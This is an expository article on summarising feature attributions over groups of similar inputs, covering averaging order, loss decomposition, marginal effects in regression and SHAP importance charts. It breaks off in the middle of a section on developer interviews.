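# Explaining groups of similar inputs by averaging attributions

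## What a group explanation is and how its loss is measured

A group explanation is a single account of why a machine-learning model produces its outputs for a set of similar inputs. Researchers usually build one from attributions. An attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to one output. For example, a bank might want one explanation for all the young applicants its model turned down, and the simplest way to get one is to average their attributions. The average is short and easy to read, but it discards whatever was particular to each applicant, and an exact formula gives the amount lost.

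### Attributions and baselines

Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, from its floor area in square metres and the age of the building in years:

rent = 700 + 10 × area − 10 × age

The model predicts 1,000 euros for a 90-square-metre flat in a 60-year-old building. Dividing that figure between area and age requires something to compare the flat with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore defines an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. The idea comes from the way people assign blame to a cause by imagining what would have happened without it.

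The baseline here is the average flat in the data, which has 60 square metres and is 50 years old. The model predicts 800 euros for the baseline and 200 euros more for the flat in question. The flat's 30 extra square metres add 300 euros and its ten extra years subtract 100, so the attribution is (+300, −100). The scores add up to the difference between the two predictions, a property called completeness.

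The scores change with the baseline. Against a 50-year-old flat of 90 square metres, the same flat has the attribution (0, −100) under the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smaller example, a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit, while against (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it. Both attributions are correct for their own baselines, so an average of attributions means little unless all the group's members share a baseline.

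Four methods of computing attributions come up again and again:

- The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly.
- Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance the feature moves.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, with the most weight on the copies closest to it.
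- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveals the features one at a time and averages, over every possible order, how much each one shifts the expected output.

On the rent model, integrated gradients scores each feature as its weight times its distance from the average. SHAP gives the same scores if area and age are independent. The two methods differ on other models, such as one that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while SHAP, which averages over orders, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". A group explanation has all the peculiarities of the method used to produce it, and methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite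 a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Between one prediction and the whole model

An attribution is a local explanation, since it concerns one prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that an explanation that is accurate locally may not be accurate globally, because a feature that matters a great deal overall may be irrelevant to a given case, and vice versa. To explain a whole model, they showed users a few well-chosen cases, each with its own explanation, and did not average them.

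*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls group explanations "cohort explanations" and places them on a scale between local explanations, where each input is its own group, and global explanations, where one group contains every input. Group explanations risk aggregation bias, the error of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, try to avoid that error through the choice of groups. For each observation, they score a feature by how much predictive accuracy drops from the best model with that feature to the best model without it. They then cluster the observations into regions by these scores and give each observation the mean scores of its region. They look for regions where the scores hardly vary, because the mean can serve as an explanation of each member only in such regions.

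Averaging can come before or after the explanation. Explain-then-average computes an attribution for each member and takes their mean. Average-then-explain takes the mean of the members' inputs and computes an attribution for that. It needs only one attribution however large the group, but it requires a mean input that makes sense, which is possible for flats but not for sentences. The two orders give the same result on the linear rent model but generally differ on nonlinear models. A third option is to explain the medoid, the member closest to all the others, which is always a real input.

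### The loss of a summary

Write $a_i$ for the attribution of member $i$ in a group of $n$, $\bar a$ for the mean of these attributions, and $e$ for any single vector offered as a summary. A natural measure of what the summary loses is the mean squared distance from the members' attributions to $e$. To see what it consists of, split each difference into two steps, from the member to the mean and from the mean to the summary:

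$$a_i - e = (a_i - \bar a) + (\bar a - e)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each step plus a cross term. Over the whole group the cross terms add up to zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|a_i - e\|^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|a_i - \bar a\|^2 \;+\; \|\bar a - e\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the within-group variance, and the second is the squared distance from the summary to the group mean. In *Too Much Information Kills Information*, Xu, Chau and colleagues (2020) use the same identity, called the Centroid Lemma, for clustering data points.

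Only the second term depends on $e$, and it vanishes when $e$ is the mean. The mean is therefore the best single summary under squared error, and the loss that remains is the within-group variance. No cleverer choice of vector can get below it. (Under plain distance the best choice is a different point, the geometric median.)

The identity also shows that any other summary's loss exceeds the minimum by its squared distance from the mean attribution. The result of average-then-explain can therefore at best tie with the mean attribution on this measure. Xu and colleagues show that the mean over $m$ independent random draws has an expected extra loss equal to the variance divided by $m$. The attribution of one randomly drawn member thus has twice the minimum loss in expectation, while the mean over 20 has an expected loss 5% above the minimum. A small sample is therefore useful when each attribution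 takes many runs of the model.

Splitting a group never raises the loss if each part gets its own mean. Applying the identity inside each part, with the old overall mean as $e$, shows that the old loss is the average variance within the parts plus the average squared distance from the parts' means to the overall mean, with both averages weighted by part size. The split removes the second term, which cannot be negative. This argument assumes that the members' attributions stay fixed, so the guarantee does not hold if a method recomputes them against each new group, as the one in *CohEx* does. The loss alone also cannot determine how many groups to use, because it is zero when every member is its own group.

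For example, a group might contain two flats of 100 square metres in 50-year-old buildings and two of 60 square metres in 10-year-old buildings. The model predicts 1,200 euros for each, 400 above the baseline. In hundreds of euros, their attributions for area and age are (4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 4). The mean is (2, 2), which would be the right attribution for a flat of 80 square metres in a 30-year-old building, but the group contains no such flat. Each flat's attributions differ from the mean by 2 on both features, so each has a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8.

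| Summary | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| (2, 2) for all four | 8 |
| (4, 0) for all four | 16 |
| (0, 0) for all four | 16 |
| Two groups, the large flats and the new flats, each with its own mean | 0 |
| Two groups with one large and one new flat in each, each with its own mean | 8 |

The last row shows that a split can also fail to reduce the loss, because both groups still have the mean (2, 2). The medoid, in the second row, is exactly right for two flats but so wrong for the other two that its average loss is no lower than a blank explanation's. The mean has a lower squared error, although it matches none of the flats. Someone who needs an explanation that is exactly right for at least some real flats may reasonably choose the medoid.

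### Scores of opposite sign

Averaging misleads most when members' scores have opposite signs. For example, suppose two flats in 50-year-old buildings measure 90 and 30 square metres. Area contributes +3 to the first and −3 to the second, again in hundreds of euros. The mean is 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores, although area accounts for the whole difference between each flat and the baseline.

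Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, met this problem when pooling attributions across the internal channels of image networks. The arithmetic is the same as for pooling across inputs, and the scores −1, 1, 0, 0 have the same mean as four zeros. One remedy they consider is to average absolute values, which gives zero only if every score is zero. For the two flats this average is 3, which correctly marks area as important but loses the direction of its effect, since two flats at +3 would also give 3. It also describes the members less well than the plain mean, with a squared loss of 18 against 9. The absolute average should be labelled as a measure of the size of a feature's effects. Reporting the variance next to the ordinary mean is often more informative, because it distinguishes a mean of 0 with a variance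 of 9 from one with a variance of 0.

### Fidelity to members and fidelity to the model

All of these losses compare attributions with other attributions. Computing them requires no further run of the model, so they cannot show whether the members' attributions were right. The field's terms tend to blur the difference between matching members' attributions and explaining the model correctly. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They reserve "fidelity" for how well an explanation captures the model's actual decision-making. Here, fidelity to members means how close a group explanation is to each member's own attribution, and fidelity to the model means how well an explanation predicts what the model does when someone changes the input or the model's internal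 components.

A deletion test is the usual way to check fidelity to the model. The tester replaces features with a neutral value, one at a time from the highest score down, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) uses an early version that perturbs image regions in order of their scores. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the test its present name and added the reverse test, insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first.

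One of the large flats in the group of four has the attribution (4, 0), which ranks area first. Resetting area to the baseline first lowers the prediction from 1,200 to 800, while resetting the other feature first leaves it unchanged. The group mean, (2, 2), differs from the flat's own attribution and ranks the two features equally, so it is no better than chance for choosing which to reset first.

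A group explanation can also do poorly on one kind of fidelity and well on the other. Suppose two flats have the attributions (9, 1) and (3, 1). Their mean is (6, 1), with a squared error of 9 for each flat, more than in the group of four. But the mean still ranks area first, as both flats' own attributions do, so it produces exactly the same deletion curves, which depend only on the order of the scores and not on their size.

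The opposite failure can occur in a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this model to show what is wrong with plain gradients. The gradient is zero at 2, 3 and 4, so a group of these three inputs has a mean attribution of zero and no within-group variance, which is perfect fidelity to members. But resetting the feature to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, so the group explanation repeats an error found in every member's attribution.

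More elaborate methods can have the same problem. Amoukou and Brunel analyse a model that uses features 1 and 2 when a sixth feature is at most zero, and features 3 and 4 otherwise. They prove that SHAP generally gives some credit to features 3 and 4 even for inputs on the first branch, where changing those features alone does nothing. This happens because SHAP also includes cases in which the sixth feature is unknown and the other branch might apply. The scores are defensible as a broader comparison, but they mislead anyone who wants to know how changing a feature alone would affect the model's output for a given input. Averaging over a tight group of similar inputs does not remove this misleading credit.

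Another test of fidelity to the model is consistency, which *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines as the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same predicted label. It suits groups particularly well because their members share an explanation. SHAP has perfect consistency, since its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant. A group average is guaranteed this only if its members' predictions agree, as they do in the group of four. If the model labelled every flat above 1,000 euros as expensive, all four would get the label, and the summary (2, 2) would have perfect consistency even though it describes none of them.

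In a deletion test, the output may fall simply because a photograph with patches of grey is unlike anything in the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. The result also depends on the replacement value and is hard to interpret without it. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, where integrated gradients is among the optimal methods if deletion sets features to zero, but the plain gradient is optimal if deletion adds random noise. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images far from the model's normal inputs. Both tests remain standard. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, scores methods by the insertion area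 minus the deletion area, and also reports how the scores change with the choice of perturbation.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared individual and averaged attributions against a model's behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP scores for each classifier. Then, for 100 sentences, they switched features off one by one and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

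The sentence's own attribution seemed to rank features by importance far better than the dataset average did, but much of this lead came from inactive features. Many features that rank high on average are inactive in a given sentence, and switching those off does nothing. With only active features in the comparison, the mean rank correlations with the measured effects were as follows.

| Classifier | Effect | Sentence's own attribution | Dataset average |
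|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Size | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The average predicted the size of effects about as well as the sentence's own attribution with the linear classifier (the difference was not statistically significant) and clearly better with the neural network, perhaps because averaging removes some noise. It predicted the direction of effects much worse with both. An attribution that is closer to the sentence's own therefore does not always predict effect size better. The correlations for the individual attributions are weak throughout, likely in part because the SHAP scores explain the small classifiers, while the interventions measure the language model. The study also covers only one small model and one task, and its "group" is an entire dataset, which is far more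 varied than a set of similar inputs.

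## Regression models: the effect for the average case and the average effect

Political scientists and econometricians had to choose an order of averaging long before anyone computed attributions for neural networks. Many of their questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a person voted or whether a country fell into civil war. A common tool for these is logistic regression, or logit. It adds up the features with fixed weights, as the rent model does, and then turns the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. If $x$ stands for the features and $\beta$ for the weights, the probability is

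$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x\beta}}$$

The marginal effect of feature $k$ is the rate at which the probability changes with that feature. It is the gradient under another name:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_k} = p(1-p)\,\beta_k$$

The weight $\beta_k$ is the same for everyone, but $p(1-p)$ differs from person to person. With a weight of 0.4, the marginal effect is 0.1 for someone whose probability is 50% and 0.019 for someone at 95%, where the curve is nearly flat. A researcher who wants one figure for the population has to average either the cases or their effects.

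Hanmer and Kalkan (2013), in *Behind the Curve*, compared the two ways of doing it. The "average case" approach usually sets the features to their sample means and computes the effect for that one imaginary person, which is average-then-explain. The "observed value" approach computes the effect for each real person and then takes the mean, which is explain-then-average. With $f$ for the slope of the curve, they wrote the difference as an inequality:

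$$f(\bar x\beta)\,\beta_k \;\neq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i\beta)\,\beta_k$$

The two sides are equal in a plain linear regression, where $f$ is constant, but almost never in a logit or in a probit, a similar model that uses the cumulative normal curve.

### The average voter

Hanmer and Kalkan surveyed the 2006 issues of three leading political science journals. Among articles with models of this type, 68% reported effects for the average case and 1% averaged over observed values. Another 15% did not make their method clear, and the rest gave only coefficients or odds ratios. A likely reason for the imbalance is that two popular software packages used the average case by default. Limited computing power cannot explain it, because Rosenstone and Wolfinger had already averaged over observed values in a 1978 study of voter turnout.

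The argument against this habit is that political scientists form theories about populations, such as American voters, and take care to draw representative samples. Hanmer and Kalkan knew of no theory about 48-year-old white women who are politically independent and earn $40,000 to $45,000. Someone who wants to know how an electoral reform would change turnout among Americans needs the average effect over Americans, which may be larger or smaller than the effect on one such woman.

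The average case may not exist. If 12% of a sample is black, the average respondent is 12% black. In the 2004 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, the mean age was 47, but the mean of age squared was 2,528, the square of about 50. A model that includes both terms therefore gives the average respondent an age of 47 in one term and about 50 in the other. Nearly a fifth of the average-case articles reported setting variables of these kinds to their means. A mean DNA sequence would similarly have fractions of a letter at each position. Using the most common value for yes-or-no features avoids the fractions, but there may still be nobody with that combination of features.

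That happened in the article's example, a probit model of the choice between George W. Bush and John Kerry in the same survey. The average case was a white, politically independent woman of 48 with an associate degree, moderate views and mild disapproval of the Iraq war, and no respondent matched her on every feature.

| Quantity | Average case | Average over respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of voting for Bush | 60% | 51% |
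| The same, for someone who thinks the economy is much better | 87% | 64% |
| Change if that view goes from "the same" to "somewhat worse" | 17 points | 4 points |

Bush's official share of the vote was also 51%, which Hanmer and Kalkan count in favour of averaging over respondents. But a logit with a constant term always reproduces the share of yes answers in its own sample, and a probit comes close, so the match mostly shows that the sample resembled the electorate. The last row matters more, because it shows two estimates of what sounds like the same effect, both from one fitted model, and one is four times the other.

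### Effects that differ in size and sign

The observed-value approach does not specify how to change the feature under study. To measure the effect of a change, researchers often set that feature to one fixed value for everybody, then to another, and compare the average predictions. Becker (2018), in *Behind the Curve and Beyond*, objected that this moves people away from their own place on the curve. His alternative shifts each person by the same amount around their existing value. In simulations with 36 combinations of settings, a fixed change from the lower to the upper quartile overstated the effect of the equivalent shift by a factor of more than 1.5 in the worst case. The two methods' results agreed when the feature varied little or had a small weight.

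Becker calls the difference a bias, which assumes that the effect around people's present values is the right target. A government that plans to equalize people's circumstances would want to use the fixed values instead. Choosing between the two is like choosing a baseline, because it determines what each person is compared with.

A more basic objection is that any average hides differences between cases. In *Not-So-Average After All*, Radean and Beger follow the observed-value approach but plot the effect for every case. One of their examples is a logit model of civil war with 7,140 observations, each a country in a given year between 1945 and 2000. The average risk that a war would break out was 1.6%. Raising the logarithm of income per head by one unit, which nearly triples income, lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points on average. For Indonesia in 1950, the model put the risk at 53%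 and the reduction at 9 points, even though the average reduction seems too small to act on.

A confidence interval around the average effect measures uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of individual effects. In the civil war data, only 43% of cases had effects inside the interval. In a simulation where a second feature had three times the weight of the first, 6% did. With ten times as much data, the share dropped to about 3% because the larger sample narrowed the interval, even though the effects were somewhat less spread out.

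The average effect can also differ in sign from the effect for a particular case. Radean and Beger also examined a model with three ordered outcomes: peace, government repression and civil war. India and Madagascar had similar incomes per head in 1985, but a one-unit rise in log income lowered the predicted risk of repression by 4.3 points in Madagascar and raised it by 3.7 points in India, where much of the risk of civil war turned into a risk of repression. On average, the same rise at India's level of income lowered the risk of repression by 3.8 points, so reading that average as a forecast for India would be a clear case of aggregation bias.

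Radean and Beger recommend reporting the effect for every case when the cases matter individually, as countries do. This takes no extra computation under the observed-value approach, which already calculates every individual effect to get the mean. Other methods average marginal effects within subspaces where they vary little. But the differences between individual effects come from the model, and they describe real countries only as well as its S-shaped curve does. The civil war model gives log income a weight of −0.36 in every country, and Indonesia's 9 points are 0.36 × 0.53 × 0.47. This calculation doesn't show that Indonesia responded to wealth differently from other countries, only that the model placed it on the steep part of the curve.

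### When the order matters

Let $A(x)$ be the score that an attribution method gives to one feature at input $x$, with the baseline held fixed. Explain-then-average produces the mean of the $A(x_i)$, and average-then-explain produces $A(\bar x)$. The two agree for every group if $A$ is affine (a constant plus a fixed multiple of each feature), as the integrated gradients scores on the rent model are. If $A$ is continuous but not affine, the two disagree for some pair of inputs.

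The size of the gap follows from a Taylor expansion around the mean input. Write $d_i = x_i - \bar x$ for a member's deviation from the mean, $g$ for the gradient of $A$ at the mean and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives there, which measures curvature. Then

$$A(x_i) \approx A(\bar x) + g^\top d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_i^\top H d_i$$

In the average over the group, the middle term disappears because the deviations cancel. The last term contains products of deviations, and the averages of these products are the entries of the group's covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This leaves

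$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A(x_i) \;\approx\; A(\bar x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

where the trace, tr, amounts to multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the results. To second order, then, the gap is half the attribution's curvature times the group's covariance. With a single feature, it is half the second derivative times the variance.

The logistic curve is a convenient test. Its slope is 0.25 at zero, and the second derivative of the slope there is −0.125.

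| Members | Slope at the mean | Mean of the slopes | Second-order estimate of that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.234 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.045 | −0.313 |

The formula is nearly exact for the close pair, but for the distant pair it gives a negative slope, which is impossible on a curve that always rises. The slope bends downwards near zero and levels off further out, but the formula extends the bend at zero all the way to 3.

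In their *Supplemental Information*, Hanmer and Kalkan use this expansion to predict which approach gives the larger effect, which depends on the curvature at the average case. The effect for the average case is larger when that case's probability is between about 21% and 79% in a logit, or between about 16% and 84% in a probit. Outside those ranges, the average effect is larger. In count models, which use an exponential curve, the average effect is always larger.

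In their simulations, the marginal effect for the average case could be larger or smaller than the average marginal effect. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each from a probit model with three features. In the main version, the average case had a probability of one half, and the marginal effect of one feature was 0.400 for the average case but 0.230 on average. In another version, the average case had a probability of about 4%, and the effect was 0.076 for the average case but 0.135 on average.

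The difference remained with 100,000 cases, where the main version still gave 0.399 and 0.230. The fifth edition of William Greene's widely used econometrics textbook had suggested that the two approaches converge in large samples, but Greene corrected this in the sixth. The formula shows that they do not converge, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the covariance but does not make the covariance smaller.

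However, the formula estimates the size of the gap poorly. In the main version, the weighted sum of the features has a variance of about 1.92, so the second-order estimate of the average effect is 0.017, far below the actual 0.230. For groups this varied, the formula indicates only the direction of the gap, which is how Hanmer and Kalkan use it.

The simulations also tested what happens when a researcher leaves a relevant feature out of the model. When the missing feature was unrelated to the others, omitting it shifted the average-case effect of the feature above by 0.097 and the average effect by only 0.001. When the two features had a correlation of 0.5, the errors were similar, at 0.059 and 0.054. The average effect is therefore more robust in some conditions. Hanmer and Kalkan do not say that it is closer to the truth in general, since each approach has its own true value.

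### Features that interact

When a model multiplies features, the gap depends on how they vary together within the group. Suppose two drugs work only in combination, and a model predicts the benefit as $f = x_1x_2$, the product of the two doses. Along the straight path from a baseline of zero for both doses, the gradient for the first drug equals the second drug's dose at that point, which averages $x_2/2$ over the path. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by $x_1$, so the first drug's score is $x_1x_2/2$, and the second drug's score is the same.

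One patient takes the doses (2, 0) and another takes (0, 2). Neither benefits, and both have the attribution (0, 0). But their mean dose is (1, 1), for which the model predicts a benefit of 1 and integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each drug. Average-then-explain therefore attributes to the drugs a benefit that neither patient received. The scores are correct for a patient who takes one dose of each drug, but nobody in the group does. As a summary of the two patients' attributions, (0.5, 0.5) has a squared error of 0.5, while the mean attribution, (0, 0), has no error.

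The second-order formula is exact here because the score is quadratic. The mixed second derivative of each score is 0.5 and the covariance between the doses is −1. The correction is therefore −0.5, which lowers each score from 0.5 to 0.

Now replace the two patients with one who takes nothing and one who takes (2, 2). The mean input is still (1, 1), so average-then-explain still returns (0.5, 0.5). The members' attributions are now (0, 0) and (2, 2), with a mean of (1, 1). Average-then-explain cannot tell a group that combines the drugs from one that never does, because the mean input contains no trace of the covariance. (Explanations built from the difference between two groups' means discard it as well.)

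Whether the two orders agree depends on the attribution method as well as the model. The plain gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is affine, so averaging the inputs first or the gradients afterward gives (1, 1) for either pair of patients.

Even when averaging before attribution and averaging after it give the same summary, that summary can be far from every member's score. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) apply integrated gradients to a product of two features with a baseline of (2, 2). The first feature scores about 3.5 for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for (3, 100), although it rises from 2 to 3 in both. They consider this misleading, since only the second feature differs between the inputs. If these two inputs form a group, the first feature's score is 27.25 in either order, nearly 24 away from both members' scores. The orders agree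 because only the second feature varies and the score is affine in that feature.

### Neural networks and cluster centres

A direct test on a neural network would compute both summaries for each group of inputs and compare them with the members' own attributions. A literature search found no published experiment of this kind. The closest work either corrects a calculation at the mean input or explains the centre of a cluster.

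Chattopadhyay and colleagues do the former for a network's outputs rather than its attributions. They want the average output when one input feature is held at a chosen value while the others vary as they do in the training data. To estimate it, they evaluate the network once at the mean input and add half the trace of its second derivatives times the covariance, the same correction as above. This avoids running the whole training set through the network for every chosen value. A shortcut for computing the correction cut the time from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds per computation on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Correcting a gradient attribution in the same way would require the network's third derivatives, because the gradient is already a first derivative.

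The correction also assumes a smooth network, but many networks are not smooth because they use ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A ReLU's gradient is 0 at −1 and 1 at 3, with a mean of 0.5, but at the mean input, 1, the gradient is 1. The curvature there is zero, so the formula predicts no gap between these two values. A network built only from ReLUs is linear around almost every input, and its gradient changes in jumps that second derivatives at one point do not capture.

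The main reason to explain cluster centres is to save time. *C-SHAP* (Ranjbaran, Recupero and colleagues, 2025) groups a dataset with k-means, which assigns each input to the cluster with the nearest mean. It then computes SHAP values for the cluster means, or centroids, instead of the individual inputs. On a diabetes dataset, this cut the time to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, from 421 seconds to 0.39.

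Ranjbaran and colleagues compared the features that each method selected as important. The selections were identical for four types of model, including random forests and logistic regression, but differed for a fifth, XGBoost, which also combines decision trees. This is encouraging for anyone who only needs a list of important features, but it does not show that a centroid's scores are close to those of its cluster's members. Two sets of scores can lead to the same selection and still differ in size or sign. K-means keeps the inputs in each cluster close together, which makes the gap small if the attribution changes smoothly, but the predictions of decision trees change in steps. Computing SHAP values for a few members of each cluster and measuring their distance from the centroid's values would directly estimate the error from using the centroid, with little extra computation.

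None of those five models is a neural network, but Ranjbaran and colleagues cite an earlier method, ClusteredSHAP, which used k-means to reduce the number of gradient computations for a network that classifies heart recordings. It took 10.6 seconds per recording, compared with 24.5 seconds for a standard gradient-based version of SHAP. These times don't show how well the results match the members' own attributions.

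In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) save time without inventing an average input. They pick a small set of real data points whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full dataset. They use this set as the background data for SHAP and similar methods, or as the sample over which to average explanations. In tests on more than 50 datasets, the resulting explanations were often as accurate as those from a random sample two to three times larger.

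They also tried k-medoids, which represents each cluster by a real member, and report that clustering often leads to larger errors. One likely reason is that cluster centres lie closer together than the data they replace, so using them underestimates the covariance that the average of a curved attribution depends on. The errors they report are in averages over a whole dataset, but a sample that reproduces such an average well can still reveal little about any one member.

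## SHAP importance charts: one average over a whole dataset

The group explanation that data scientists see most often is the bar chart that the SHAP software package draws to show which features matter most to a model. It treats a whole dataset as one group. The package computes SHAP scores for every input, takes their absolute values, averages these for each feature and sorts the features by the result. This is explain-then-average with an extra step that removes the signs before averaging. The guide to SHAP's *bar plot* demonstrates the chart on a model that predicts from 1990s census data whether a person earned over $50,000. The chart shows at most ten bars unless the user asks for more.

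### Why the bars have no sign

Without that step, the chart would often be blank. SHAP compares each prediction with the average output over some background data. If the background is the same dataset, every feature's signed scores average exactly zero. In the rent model, for example, area's score is 10 × (area − average area), and deviations from an average sum to zero.

The same is true of nonlinear models. Averaged over the dataset, the expected output is the same however many features SHAP has revealed, so revealing one more shifts it by zero on average. (Some versions of SHAP fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The average shifts can then differ from zero, but a feature's shift in one order cancels its shift in the reverse order.)

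The mean attribution is then zero for every feature, so it can't be used to rank them. Each bar instead shows how far a feature's scores typically are from zero.

Taking the absolute value after averaging gives a different ranking. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both versions to choose which parts of a time series to keep. For a feature with scores $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, they are

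$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i|$$

The version on the left gives less weight to features whose scores have mixed signs, while the one on the right picks out the most active features whatever their sign. Both worked well in that paper's experiments. But the left-hand version needs a baseline other than the dataset's own average, or it will be zero for every feature.

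### What a bar leaves out

Each bar in a SHAP importance chart averages the absolute values of a feature's attributions, so a long bar for age doesn't show whether age raises or lowers the prediction. It also doesn't show whether age matters moderately for everyone or enormously for a few people.

For example, suppose a bank's model subtracts 20 points from an applicant's credit score for a past bankruptcy and adds 1 point for owning a home. One applicant in a hundred has been bankrupt, half own homes, and the two features are unrelated. The SHAP scores, measured against the average applicant, are as follows.

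| | Bankruptcy | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | −19.8 for 1%, +0.2 for 99% | +0.5 for half, −0.5 for half |
| Mean absolute score | 0.396 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared score | 3.96 | 0.25 |
| Largest absolute score | 19.8 | 0.5 |

Home ownership gets the longer bar, although it never moves a prediction by more than half a point from the average. The mean squared score, which here equals the within-group variance, reverses the ranking because squaring gives large scores more weight. SHAP's developers acknowledge in the guide to the *beeswarm plot*, a chart with one dot per input for each feature, that the default order favours broad average impact over rare but large effects. They suggest sorting by the largest absolute score to find those rare effects.

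Sampling can also easily miss rare effects. Baniecki and colleagues point out that computing explanations on a random sample can change the ranking of features. A sample of 100 applicants from a large pool has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a bankruptcy. In that case, the bar for bankruptcy would shrink from 0.396 to 0.2, even with the full dataset as the background.

A model can depend on a feature even if its bar is zero. Suppose a fraud detector outputs 1 if an order's billing and delivery countries match and 0 if they don't. In a dataset where they always match, the output is always 1 and both features have SHAP scores of zero for every order. But changing either country alone would change the output to 0. This matters to anyone who uses the chart to decide which features to drop, a practice that *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) examines.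 Some methods are designed to measure importance across a whole dataset, but that paper notes that scientists often aggregate the scores of individual predictions instead. According to *φ-Table* (2025), the usual result is a ranking by size, without a statistical summary of direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability.

### Four rankings of the same scores

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, tested what happens when developers see more than one ranking. The team included Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. They trained one model on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. They trained another on NHANES, a long-running US health survey, to predict the risk of death. For each model, they ranked the features by four statistics:

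- The mean absolute score is the usual bar.
- The range is the highest score minus the lowest, without absolute values. It finds features that strongly affect at least a few people.
- The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th. It finds features that strongly affect a larger share of people.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

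Age had the longest bar in both models, but the ranks of other features varied widely with the measure used. In the Adult model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute score, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34% of people.

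Capital gain shows that the usual chart can exaggerate how widely a feature matters, as well as hide a rare effect. Each bar combines how often a feature matters with how much, so a bar of moderate length could mean a large effect on a few inputs or a small effect on many.

In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked high by typical range. The large range for red cells may therefore come from a few outliers. However, the typical range leaves out any effect confined to fewer than 5% of people at either end. In the bank example, bankruptcy has a typical range of 0 despite a range of 20. Okeson and colleagues call their choices of percentiles and of three top features somewhat arbitrary.

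### What developers did with them

In the summer of 2020, the team interviewed ten developers who had experience with explanation tools in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. Nine had used SHAP. The interviews covered their work in general, but all ten mentioned ranking features by mean absolute score. They used the rankings to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features were plausible, choose features for closer study and explain the model to colleagues. But one called ranking features "a somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some complained that the mean misses rare features with large effects.

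Seven of the ten participants returned for a second interview of about an hour. Four worked with the Adult model, and the three who most often handled medical data worked with NHANES. Each first saw a notebook with the usual bar chart, then one with all four rankings. Both notebooks also contained plots of the individual scores. With each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer and what they would do next to debug it.

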